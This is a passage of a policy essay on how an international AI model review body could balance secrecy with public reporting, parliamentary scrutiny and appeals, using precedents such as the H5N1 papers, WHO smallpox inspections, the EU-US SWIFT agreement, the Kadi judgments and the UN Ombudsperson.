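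Even a vague statement must be true as readers will understand it. "We found no evidence that the model can help make a pathogen" is misleading if, according to the annex, the reviewers ran out of time to look. The overseer should therefore read the public summary alongside the annex. Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal sensitive information when combined, so the body could give a specialist who has not read the annex a week to work out what the draft summary leaves out. If the specialist succeeds, the authors should cut more.

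### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to the journal *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

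The US government, which had helped fund both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The recommendation became public on 20 December 2011, but the board could not compel the journals to follow it. The editor of *Science* said the journal's response would depend on the government finding a way to give the full text to scientists and health officials who needed it, for instance to watch for the same mutations in wild birds.

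Nobody found a workable way to share the full text with only selected people. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, in dozens of countries, and then stop those people from passing the text on. American law made this harder. The government might have had to release papers in its possession under freedom-of-information rules, and export controls exempted openly published research but not text shared selectively. In February 2012, 22 experts and officials at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva reached a consensus, with some American reservations, that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay than to publish them with parts missing.

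The US board met again on 29 and 30 March and reversed its advice. By then it had received revised manuscripts, and Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. All 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and they voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority concluded that the details would not immediately enable misuse, that knowing the mutations might help health officials spot a dangerous strain, and that other countries would cooperate less if the United States restricted information about a virus they had supplied.

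In a letter that soon leaked, board member Michael Osterholm argued that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted, and that the board had heard too little from experts with no stake in the research. The US National Institutes of Health rejected the accusation. Many virologists had the opposite complaint, that the first recommendation had been pointless. Fouchier had already described his main results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and some of the mutations existed in nature.

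Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it in April 2012. *Science* published his paper that June, almost ten months after he submitted it.

The board's biggest mistake was to recommend redaction before anyone knew how the full text would reach the people who needed it. A review body should agree in advance on who will receive the full text, including some health officials outside the member states. The board also judged the danger on an incomplete account of how sick the ferrets became, which a few questions to Fouchier could have corrected. But the delay seems defensible, because the board could still recommend publication later, whereas it could not have recalled the papers if it had approved them in December. Osterholm's criticism is harder to assess from outside. The review body could avoid a similar dispute by letting members who oppose publication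 choose some of the speakers.

### The smallpox stores

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. It now allows only two laboratories to keep the virus, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one at a Russian research centre called Vector, near Novosibirsk. WHO sends inspectors to each, normally every two years. They examine how the laboratory contains the virus, trains its staff, controls access to the freezers, keeps its inventory and prepares for emergencies. A separate WHO committee must approve any research that uses the live virus.

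In 2007 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, asked for the inspection reports to be published with sensitive scientific and security details removed. A state that distrusts both the United States and Russia can therefore read what the inspectors found at each laboratory. The committee also publishes accounts of its meetings, which cover the research and the virus stocks. Member states receive reports at the Assembly, where they have argued for decades over whether to destroy the stocks.

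WHO can publish so much because its inspectors mainly report on how the laboratories guard the virus. WHO can delete the position of a camera or the model of a lock and leave most of the report intact. In the bird flu papers, the dangerous details were the scientific result, so redaction removed what other scientists most wanted to read. Because WHO inspects on a regular schedule, both laboratories expect a visit and a report. Publishing a report therefore does not imply that either has done something wrong, and other states can notice if one fails to appear.

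WHO's inspectors can vouch only for the two laboratories they visit. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storage room at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus that had been there since about the 1950s. Nobody could have learned about the vials from a published inspection report.

An AI review body could follow the smallpox reports when it describes how it stores weights and hazardous records. Twice a year it could publish the number of copies it holds, any lost devices or broken seals, and whether it has repaired the faults found in the previous inspection. It needs the three-question test mainly for findings about what a model can do.

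### Experts whom the company chose

In November 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a new attack on lattice cryptography, and the company had to decide what to publish. This kind of encryption relies on hard mathematical problems about grids of points, and two US standards for resisting future quantum computers use it. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. It published the papers on 30 November.

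The same day, the experts issued their own statement as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), titled *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They explained that the attack was no practical threat to the two standards. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. However, they expected the attack to improve and wanted standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even if these were less efficient.

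Anthropic chose who saw the drafts. CIRG says only that the company shared them with "several of us", so some of its 21 listed members may have had much less than two weeks with them. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the members serve in a personal capacity, and that Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group. Weis said it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". On its website, the group did not explain how it chooses incidents, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority. Neither the group nor Anthropic appears to have explained who picked the members.

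Nothing in the statement suggests the experts went easy on Anthropic. They could check the mathematics in the drafts, but apparently not how hard the company had looked for other attacks. They attributed to Anthropic the reassuring claim that it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. If the models had spent a month on one system and ten minutes on another, the company could truthfully have reported "no improvement" for both. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each.

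Publication let people Anthropic had not chosen check the work. One day later, Ryan (2026) of the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. He explained that the attack gains its advantage only at sizes much larger than the standards use, and named a third algorithm, FN-DSA, that specialists should reassess. He advised organisations to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to lose secrets through a mistake made while rushing to change their encryption than through the attack.

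The two weeks of secrecy also allowed speculation to spread. By 28 November, rumours of a major break in encryption had reached the press, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase felt it had to tell customers that it knew of no immediate practical threat. News of CIRG's formation added to the speculation because its website already listed a "forthcoming" statement.

A review body should choose its outside experts from a list that the member states approve before any case arises. In each statement, the experts should also disclose who selected them, how long they had, and what they asked for but did not get.

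### A warning without its evidence

On 2 December, two days after Anthropic published its papers, the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. But the NSA said in a joint statement with two other US agencies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

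Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice papers. He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he said questions about who had made it should go to the NSA.

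The discoverers identified themselves in a joint statement on 5 December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did disclose that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new US standards. This is a good example of a vague but useful statement. Users can infer from it that they should replace the old encryption instead of waiting for a software fix, although it also gives attackers a reason to start looking for the weaknesses.

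The warning had some effect. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the NSA's call the same day (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws ‘have always existed’*). Anthropic and OpenAI also moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Their earlier date is fairly persuasive support for the warning, since they have seen the evidence and a hurried migration is expensive. The other six companies may also have seen more than the public did.

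But hospitals and banks could not learn from the warning how quickly to act. Britain kept its existing timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems, while the NSA wanted the most sensitive American networks to speed up at once. Both may be right, since they were advising different people, but outsiders can't judge whether the advice fits the danger. States without access to the classified channels had even less information.

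People can reasonably follow a warning without evidence if the recommended action makes sense anyway. Governments had been asking organisations to replace this encryption for years, so a false alarm would mostly make them replace it sooner than necessary. A review body that told seven states to stop using a particular model would be asking for much more, because it could ruin the company's launch. It would therefore need to give a stronger public justification than the NSA gave for its warning.

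The body could strengthen such a warning without revealing the evidence. It could deposit the evidence with the overseer, publish a hash of the file and set a date for releasing the contents or explaining why they must stay secret. The hash would later let others verify that nobody had rewritten the evidence, but not that the evidence was sound. To judge that, experts nominated by the member state that most doubts the warning should read the file and say publicly whether they agree. Whitehouse's confirmation helped, but a rival state's agreement would convince more people, since Britain is a close ally of the United States and had learned of the discovery from it.

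### When governments and companies control publication

A government can order a testing agency to stop publishing. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The instruction came within days of Executive Order 14409, which created the classified US review process.

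The centre was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

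Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer ABC News' specific questions about the centre. Some of the centre's findings may well be dangerous to publish, but stopping all publication also hides the harmless ones. Outsiders can no longer tell a model that passed from one that nobody tested.

Freedom-of-information law has not made the missing information public. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the US government declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September.

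Companies also try to control what reviewers publish. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the private talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One idea discussed was to have company staff watch the evaluators work.

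Stan (2026) noted in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports. OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over a report as a whole. Its normal practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers when the cuts were large.

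A week after the apparent change, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company said it cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The review body should treat these reasons differently, because publishing a way to bypass a model's safeguards can hurt the public, while publishing a figure for training compute mostly helps competitors. Training compute also triggers scrutiny under the EU AI Act, so a company that kept the figure entirely secret could hide whether the rule applied.

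Trade secrets still deserve some protection, so their holder could have ten days to propose cuts to the public summary, with a reason for each. The reviewers would decide, and the overseer would settle disputes. The summary should mark each cut with its rough length and whether the reason is public danger, a state secret or a trade secret. If most of the cuts are for trade secrets, readers will know that the secrecy mainly serves the holder.

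### A minimum public record

Some facts about a review should be public even when nearly all the findings are secret. For the model in the invented case, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Published information |
|---|---|
| Begun | 3 March |
| Closed | 12 May |
| Duration | 70 days, 12 of them spent waiting for access |
| Outcome | May proceed, with filters against biological questions |
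| Legal basis | The mandate's article on models above the compute threshold |
| Dissents | One reviewer of nine, on how to grade the virology tests |
| Overdue reports | Public summary eight days late, because a supplying state had not replied |

De Mooy wants the US government to provide similar information in yearly statistics and to give prompt notice of any restriction and its basis. If the reviewing authority fails to report, she suggests measures including a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general (an official who investigates an agency from within) and a public log of every waiver or extension. If the lapses continued, the programme would end or need renewed approval from the legislature.

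The review body could set up its registry to automatically list any report not filed by its deadline as overdue the next morning. The delay would then be visible without any official having to decide to admit it.

Intelligence officials may object that even these entries reveal secrets. Competitors can learn from the start of a review that a company has a new model. A long review suggests that the reviewers found something, which could attract thieves. If an entry lists a referral by a member state as the legal basis, a criminal group might guess that an intelligence service is watching it.

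The body can reduce most of these drawbacks by waiting to publish. Its default rules already allow short delays before it announces a review or a decision. The entry for a referral need not name the referring state or give its reasons. Secrecy about the outcome would often fail anyway, because customers notice when a company withdraws a model, as they did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

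A secret military model is the hardest case, since its existence may be classified. The body could give every review a serial number and, for a secret model, publish an entry that leaves out the names of the model and its holder. The overseer would have to approve leaving them out and check every six months whether this was still necessary. Readers would at least know that a review had begun and whether it had finished.

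American surveillance law provides some evidence that counts like these are safe to publish. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves secret surveillance inside the United States, and the government has published yearly totals of applications and approvals since the court began work in 1979. The totals can also mislead. By 2012 they showed only about a dozen rejections out of more than 30,000 applications, so critics called the court a rubber stamp. But in 2013 its presiding judge disclosed that about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period had changed substantially during the court's review. A review body should therefore also count the models that companies altered or withdrew before it decided.

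## Answering to parliaments and courts, and hearing appeals

A parliament can question its own government's ministers, call officials as witnesses and cut budgets, but it usually has no such powers over people or bodies outside its own state. A review body that belongs to seven governments may therefore answer to none of their parliaments. Suppose the body in the invented case votes five to two to restrict the trillion-parameter model. In the two outvoted states, ministers can truthfully tell their parliaments that they opposed the decision and can't reverse it. In the other five, each minister can blame the experts, whom no single parliament can summon. The company would also struggle to challenge the decision, because national courts usually can't hear a case against an international organisation.

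### The EU-US agreement on tracking terrorist finance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records stored in the United States. SWIFT kept identical records in Europe and the United States until the end of 2009. It then began storing many European messages only in Europe, so the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to keep receiving them.

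EU governments signed a temporary agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. Parliament used the veto on 11 February 2010, by 378 votes to 196. Members objected to bulk transfers of Europeans' data, weak legal remedies and the governments' haste. Negotiators strengthened the safeguards, and Parliament approved the revised version on 8 July.

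Under the revised agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that each American request for data is as narrow as possible. SWIFT may send the data only after Europol confirms this. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), Europol checked 33 requests between December 2018 and November 2021, taking two days per request on average. Europol has no access to the data that SWIFT then sends, as the European Ombudsman (2015) noted in a speech. It also has an interest in approving requests, because it receives almost half of the leads that the searches produce. In the first months it approved every request, although data protection inspectors found that the written requests were too vague to check and that American officials had supplied the missing information orally.

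The stricter control is in Washington, where four overseers monitor how the Treasury's analysts use the data. SWIFT appointed three of them and the European Commission one. An analyst must record a link to terrorism before each search, and the overseers can demand a better justification or block the search. In the same three years they checked all 29,807 searches, queried 697 and blocked 114 for being too broad. They finished every check within one working day, and the Treasury does not pass on any results before then.

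That is about ten searches per overseer per working day, so overseers can check every search when analysts type each one by hand. Reviewers who test a model may send it thousands of automated questions an hour, so a review body's overseer would have to approve the test programs in advance and read a sample of the exchanges. The overseers in Washington blocked only about 0.4% of searches. That could mean that the analysts are careful because they know someone is watching, or that the overseers are lenient.

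Every few years, a European team inspects the arrangement jointly with American counterparts and publishes a report. The 2022 team had two Commission officials and two people from national data protection authorities. They signed secrecy agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties, read some papers only at the Treasury, and let the Treasury check their draft for secrets. They examined 20 randomly chosen searches and found no breach, though some details were kept from them. Finding no breach in 20 random searches shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of all searches broke the rules, so the overseers' check of every search is much better evidence.

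The European Commission report also disclosed that the Treasury had accidentally kept a copy of some data beyond the five-year limit. The Treasury deleted it in September 2020, a week after discovering it. The agreement's remedies for individuals remain almost untested. Nobody has ever claimed redress from the United States, perhaps because few people know that they can. Someone who asks about their data can learn whether the Treasury respected their rights, but not whether it holds anything about them.

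The European Parliament had the most influence over the agreement before consenting to it. In October 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had been reading SWIFT's traffic anyway, members voted to suspend the agreement. The vote was not binding, and the Commission declined to act on it. Since the first five years ended, the agreement has renewed automatically each year unless one side gives notice. The seven parliaments in the invented case should therefore approve the mandate for only five years at a time. If one parliament refused to renew it, only that state would leave, but if that were the host state, the body would lose most of its access to the model.

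### A report that the ombudsman could not read

In 2012, Europol refused to let a member of the European Parliament (MEP) read an inspection report on how it checked the American requests. Data protection officials from EU member states had written the report. The MEP complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigated maladministration in EU institutions and had a legal right to inspect their documents. She was under a duty of confidentiality, and Europol had already agreed security arrangements for her visit.

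O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, never saw the inspectors' classified report because the US Treasury refused permission. Her decision of September 2014 explains that the Commission and the United States had agreed "technical modalities" for carrying out the agreement, under which nobody could share information from the Treasury without its written permission. The Treasury refused because the inspectors had written the report, and published a summary of it, without American consent. O'Reilly met the US ambassador, got the same answer and closed the case.

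The inspection report was a European document about a European agency, but originator control applied to it because it contained American information. The Treasury had some reason to be annoyed about the summary, but that did not justify excluding an official who was not going to publish anything. Worst of all, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents EU governments, had ever approved the technical modalities, the side document in which the Commission had given away part of the ombudsman's power.

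O'Reilly rejected the opinion that Parliament's own lawyers gave on the dispute. In a letter that Statewatch published, she warned that if the lawyers were right, agencies such as Europol would urgently need some other outside supervision. The American veto seems to have mattered more than Europol's attitude, since the European Ombudsman's staff inspected 22 Europol documents in a later inquiry.

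Even an ombudsman who has read every document can only make recommendations. O'Reilly's successor, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to reconsider withholding a risk report on the social network X, but the Commission did not follow her advice, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission in refusing to disclose*.

A review body's mandate should therefore list the people who may read everything it holds, including material from member states. The list should include the overseer, the judges of any appeal and a few cleared members of parliament. Governments would then know who these readers were before sharing a secret, and couldn't exclude them afterwards. The mandate should also make any side agreement that limits their access void unless the parliaments approve it. Some intelligence services would send less as a result, but a body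 that let governments exclude these readers couldn't promise that anyone independent had checked its work.

### Parliaments and overseers working together

National parliaments and the European Parliament have supervised Europol together since 2017, through a Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group. Each national parliament can send up to four members and the European Parliament up to 16. The group meets twice a year, questions Europol's director and can ask for documents, but can't give Europol orders. Much of the group's work is public. When Europol refused to release a document about its future, the European Ombudsman noted that the group had livestreamed a very similar discussion.

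A group of more than 100 politicians who meet twice a year can discuss Europol's priorities but can't investigate individual cases, so specialists do that. In May 2017, the European Data Protection Supervisor replaced the Europol Joint Supervisory Body, which wrote the disputed inspection report. One complaint came from a man whom Dutch police had wrongly put on terrorist watch lists. Europol told him that it had no data about him "to which you are entitled to have access". EDRi's *Rather delete than comply* reports that the supervisor found Europol had not shown why it needed to refuse him.

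In the invented case, each of the seven parliaments could send three members, including at least one from the opposition, to a joint committee of 21. The committee would question the director in public, read the closed annexes in private and receive the overseer's reports. The budget should also require the committee's approval, because a committee that can only ask questions is easy to ignore.

The other approach is for national overseers to cooperate without creating a new institution. From 2015, the bodies that oversee intelligence agencies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland each investigated how their own country's agencies exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters. They met regularly to compare methods and conclusions, but exchanged no classified information because none had an explicit legal basis for sharing it.

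*Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018), by five European intelligence oversight bodies, describes how agencies shared secrets with each other that their overseers couldn't discuss among themselves. Sometimes the overseers couldn't even discuss agreements between the agencies that they had all read, and a fact that was public in one country could be confidential in another. Each overseer could see only one side of an exchange, either how one agency had collected and sent the data or how another had used it. The overseers warned that this could leave an "oversight gap".

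Some national laws widened the gap. France, Ireland and Spain had placed information from foreign services entirely outside oversight, according to GUARDINT's *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation*. If a review body sent its findings to seven intelligence agencies, overseers in a country with such a law might be unable to ask what their own agency had done with the findings.

Five European intelligence oversight bodies proposed a modest remedy, letting overseers discuss whatever their agencies had already exchanged. This is hard to argue with, since the foreign agency already has the secret and the foreign overseer is usually at least as well vetted. Progress since then appears to have been slow. about:intel later described attempts at such cooperation as rare and their success as difficult to measure. A new mandate could include the permission from the start, which would be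 much easier than amending seven national secrecy laws afterwards.

### What a cleared member can tell voters

A member of parliament who reads a closed annex learns whether the review body did its work properly, but may not be able to tell anyone. In May 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the US Senate's intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. Voters found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked an order for the phone records of millions of people.

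Cleared members can often publish a report, but the government usually sets the conditions. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has to send its reports to the prime minister, who can insist on cuts. It sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian interference in British politics in October 2019 and could not publish it until July 2020, after a general election.

Germany gives members of its intelligence oversight committee slightly more freedom. The committee meets in secret, but it can comment publicly on a particular event if two-thirds of the members present agree. Any member who disagrees with the committee's assessment may then publish a different one.

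A review body could go further and agree in advance on a few statements that any cleared member may make without asking:

- I have read the closed annex, and received everything I asked for (or did not).
- The public summary is a fair account of the annex (or is not).
- The secret evidence supports the decision (or does not).
- I have asked the overseer to investigate.

These statements reveal nothing about the model or the sources. A member couldn't explain why a summary was unfair, describe a test or name the state that supplied a report. But if three members from different countries say a summary is unfair, colleagues without clearance have a good reason to hold up the budget. Voters would still have to trust the members' judgement, so it helps if the members come from parties that normally disagree.

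States that supply secrets also take a small risk that a member of any parliament that sees them will make them public. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, and many other countries have similar rules. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record.

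### The Kadi judgments

Parliaments can change a body's rules, but a person or company harmed by a particular decision needs a court or something like one. The main European precedent concerns Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001, a UN Security Council committee put him on its list of people associated with Al-Qaida. All UN members had to freeze the assets of people on the list, and the EU did so through a regulation. Nobody told Kadi the evidence against him, and the UN had no independent body to hear complaints.

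Kadi sued in the EU's courts. The EU argued that it had no choice, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. In 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, decided that it could not review the Security Council's decision but had to review the EU regulation that carried it out. It annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had not given him its reasons or a chance to answer them. It gave the EU three months to correct this.

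The European Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2013. The court held that the authorities must show that at least one of their reasons had a solid factual basis. They could withhold evidence from Kadi if disclosing it would damage security, but the judges would disregard any evidence they were not shown. The authorities had produced no evidence for their allegations. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its own list.

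Critics of the judgments feared that courts in every region would start to choose which UN decisions to obey. The risk is real, but the court left the Security Council free to avoid it by giving people a fair hearing itself.

A review body's decisions would be just as open to legal challenge. The body would decide to restrict the model, but the host state would have to issue the order to the company, and the company could challenge that order in the host state's courts. If the evidence came from a foreign intelligence service that refused to show it to the judges, they might strike down the order. A fair appeal inside the body also protects its immunity from lawsuits. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Germany could refuse to hear a case against the European Space Agency, partly because the people suing had another reasonable way to pursue their claim.

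### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to such lawsuits in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, which now also covers Islamic State. A person or organisation on the list can ask the Ombudsperson to review the case. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) gives the dates for one petitioner, Yassine Chekkouri:

1. On 23 June 2023 the Ombudsperson sent the request to the sanctions committee and began asking states for information.
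2. On 23 December that stage ended, and four months of dialogue with the petitioner followed. The Ombudsperson usually interviews petitioners in person.
3. On 23 April 2024 the committee received the Ombudsperson's report with a recommendation.
4. On 21 June the Ombudsperson presented the report to the committee.
5. On 23 August the committee removed Chekkouri from the list.
6. On 6 September Chekkouri received formal notice and a version of the report without the secret parts.

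The most important rule applies at the fifth step. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name on the list, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing it, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members of the committee vote to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. Before this rule, one objection could keep someone on the list for ever. Now one government that agrees with the Ombudsperson can stop the committee from overturning a recommendation. According to the United Nations, the committee had never overturned one as of May 2024.

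By September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and denying 31, so about 70% succeeded. People with the best case are the most likely to apply, so this rate does not show how many of the people on the list should not be there. The Ombudsperson asks only whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, so a successful request does not show that the original decision was wrong.

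The Ombudsperson can read secret evidence if a state agrees. The office had arrangements for this with 22 states or other partners, plus one for a single case. It prefers to sign them before a case begins, because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate. Since June 2024, petitioners have received a redacted copy of the whole report instead of a summary. States do not have to supply anything, and in the two cases completed in the six months before the September report, seven states never replied.

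The office's independence is also incomplete. The Ombudsperson may not take instructions from any government, but the UN Secretariat administers the office, and the Office of the Ombudsperson complained that it still lacked full autonomy. It has no deputy to fill in when the post is vacant, as it was for almost a year from August 2017. The UN's shortage of cash has made it hard to arrange interviews abroad. The Security Council has renewed the mandate only until June 2027, as Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* notes. The Ombudsperson handles requests from people on only one sanctions list. According to the United Nations' *Procedures for delisting*, people on another list apply through a separate official, the Focal Point.

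The judges in Kadi found that even the improved UN procedure did not guarantee effective protection by a court. The procedure has still worked better than many critics expected, mostly because of the 60-day rule. An AI review body could copy that rule but would need a faster timetable, since Chekkouri's case took over 14 months and a frontier model may be obsolete by then.

### Special advocates

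The Ombudsperson hears both sides without representing either. Some national courts instead give the accused person a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who reads the secret evidence and argues against it in closed hearings. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for people it wanted to deport on security grounds, and Canada adopted a version in 2008.

Before receiving the secret evidence, a British special advocate can talk freely with the person whose interests they represent. Afterwards, the two need the court's permission to discuss the case, and the government can object. For example, an agency might claim that the person met a terrorist in Paris on 4 May. The person may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask without revealing the claim. Advocates seldom request permission, because doing so also shows the government what the defence is planning.

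The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that a special advocate is not enough unless the person knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. In cases about a person's liberty, British judges have since required the government to disclose at least the essence of its allegations. Some special advocates thought the system could not be fixed. One of them, Ian Macdonald, resigned in 2004, complaining that the role gave false legitimacy to detention without trial.

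In an AI case, barring the special advocate from consulting the company would hide technical mistakes as well as alibis. Suppose the reviewers secretly scored a model at 34% on virology, but their program counted refusals as correct answers. The company's engineers might notice this within minutes of seeing the transcripts, while a lawyer who may not consult them might never notice it. A special advocate for a holder therefore needs an independent technical expert. The advocate should also be able to send the company written questions. The overseer's staff would remove any secrets from the questions within two working days, and would not show the questions to the reviewers defending the decision.

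### An appeal for the invented review

The body in the invented case could have an appeal panel of three, with at least one judge and one technical expert. An official would draw the members by lot from a list of two nominees from each state, excluding nominees of the host state and of any state that referred the model. The panel needs its own staff and budget, and a deputy for each member, to avoid the UN Ombudsperson's difficulties.

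The model's holder should be able to appeal against any restriction or condition. A member state should also be able to appeal against permission to release, or nobody would challenge a review that was too lenient. Deciding which members of the public may appeal is harder. If everyone could, the panel would spend its time on campaigns organised by the company's supporters and opponents. The right could belong to people and organisations directly affected by the decision, such as a hospital that relies on the model, a scientist who can't get the dataset, or a patient whose genome is in it. They could complain that the body broke its own rules or that its public summary was misleading, but could not ask the panel to repeat the tests.

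The holder should receive the full reasoning, with the secret parts removed, five working days after a decision. At a minimum, it should learn which ability the reviewers found, which limit the model exceeded, how they tested it and what change would lead to a different decision. The UN does something similar for people who stay on its list. According to its *For Future Petitioners*, the letter explaining a refusal may contain ideas or requirements for the next attempt. The panel should ignore any evidence that a state won't let it read. If the holder can't be told even the gist of some evidence, that evidence should not be the main reason for a restriction.

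The panel should decide within 60 days. In the invented review, which ended on 12 May, the company might have until 9 June to appeal against the required filters, and the panel would have to rule by 8 August. The filters would stay on in the meantime unless the panel suspended them.

The mandate must also specify what happens if the panel is late, because otherwise the side that benefits from the delay has no reason to hurry. Irish law treats a public authority's failure to answer a request for environmental information on time as a refusal, so that the person can appeal at once. Appeals can be slow too. Ireland's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) on such appeals records 286 completed in 2024 and 424 still waiting at the end of the year, about 18 months of work at that pace. A review body needs different defaults for different appeals:

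| Who appeals | What they read | If the panel misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Holder, about a model offered as a service | Redacted reasoning; a special advocate reads the rest | The disputed condition lapses |
| Holder, about publishing weights or data | The same | The restriction continues for 30 days at a time, if five of seven states vote for it each time |
| Member state | The version for member states | The decision stands, but the state may restrict the model on its own territory |
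| Affected public | Public summary, and a reason for each cut | The complaint counts as refused, and they may take their own government to court |

As with the review deadline, the default is more lenient for services than for published weights. A dangerous service could still run without filters because three people acted too slowly. For weights and data, the repeated votes stop governments from leaving the restriction in place out of inertia. States that wanted to reform UN sanctions similarly proposed that some listings expire after 36 months, according to the Charity & Security Network.

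The panel's rulings should take effect after ten days unless all seven governments reject them, which follows the UN rule. A ruling for the company would therefore survive if one government supported it, and the host state probably always would. That is acceptable for a service but too generous for publishing weights, where six votes should be enough to reject a ruling. The host state would then need the support of at least one other government.

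## Preventing espionage, leaks and political misuse

An appeal panel can correct a decision that somebody complains about, but nobody complains about a theft they haven't noticed. A review body therefore has to look for abuse itself, and the signs depend on who is committing it:

| Who | What they might do | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| A member state | Steal weights through a reviewer, or pass test results to its own hackers | Its technicians insist on installing equipment themselves; its reviewers ask for details that no test needs |
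| The host state | Hide a stronger model or slow the review down | Visas arrive late; company staff have answers ready for questions that nobody has asked yet |
| The holder | Use reviews to delay a competitor | Complaints about a rival cluster just before its launch; the holder suggests conditions that only it can meet |
| Staff | Leak for money, for a government or out of conscience | Someone opens files unrelated to their task; news reports quote drafts; written objections go unanswered |
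| The review body | Gather power that the member states never gave it | It keeps material after reviews end; it renews temporary powers without debate; the overseer waits longer for documents |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it should lead to a check of the logs before anyone makes an accusation.

### How UN inspections in Iraq became a cover for spying

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes how much the commission depended on a few governments. UNSCOM started without an approved budget. Governments lent it almost all its staff and paid their salaries, and the United States provided a U-2 spy plane painted in UN colours.

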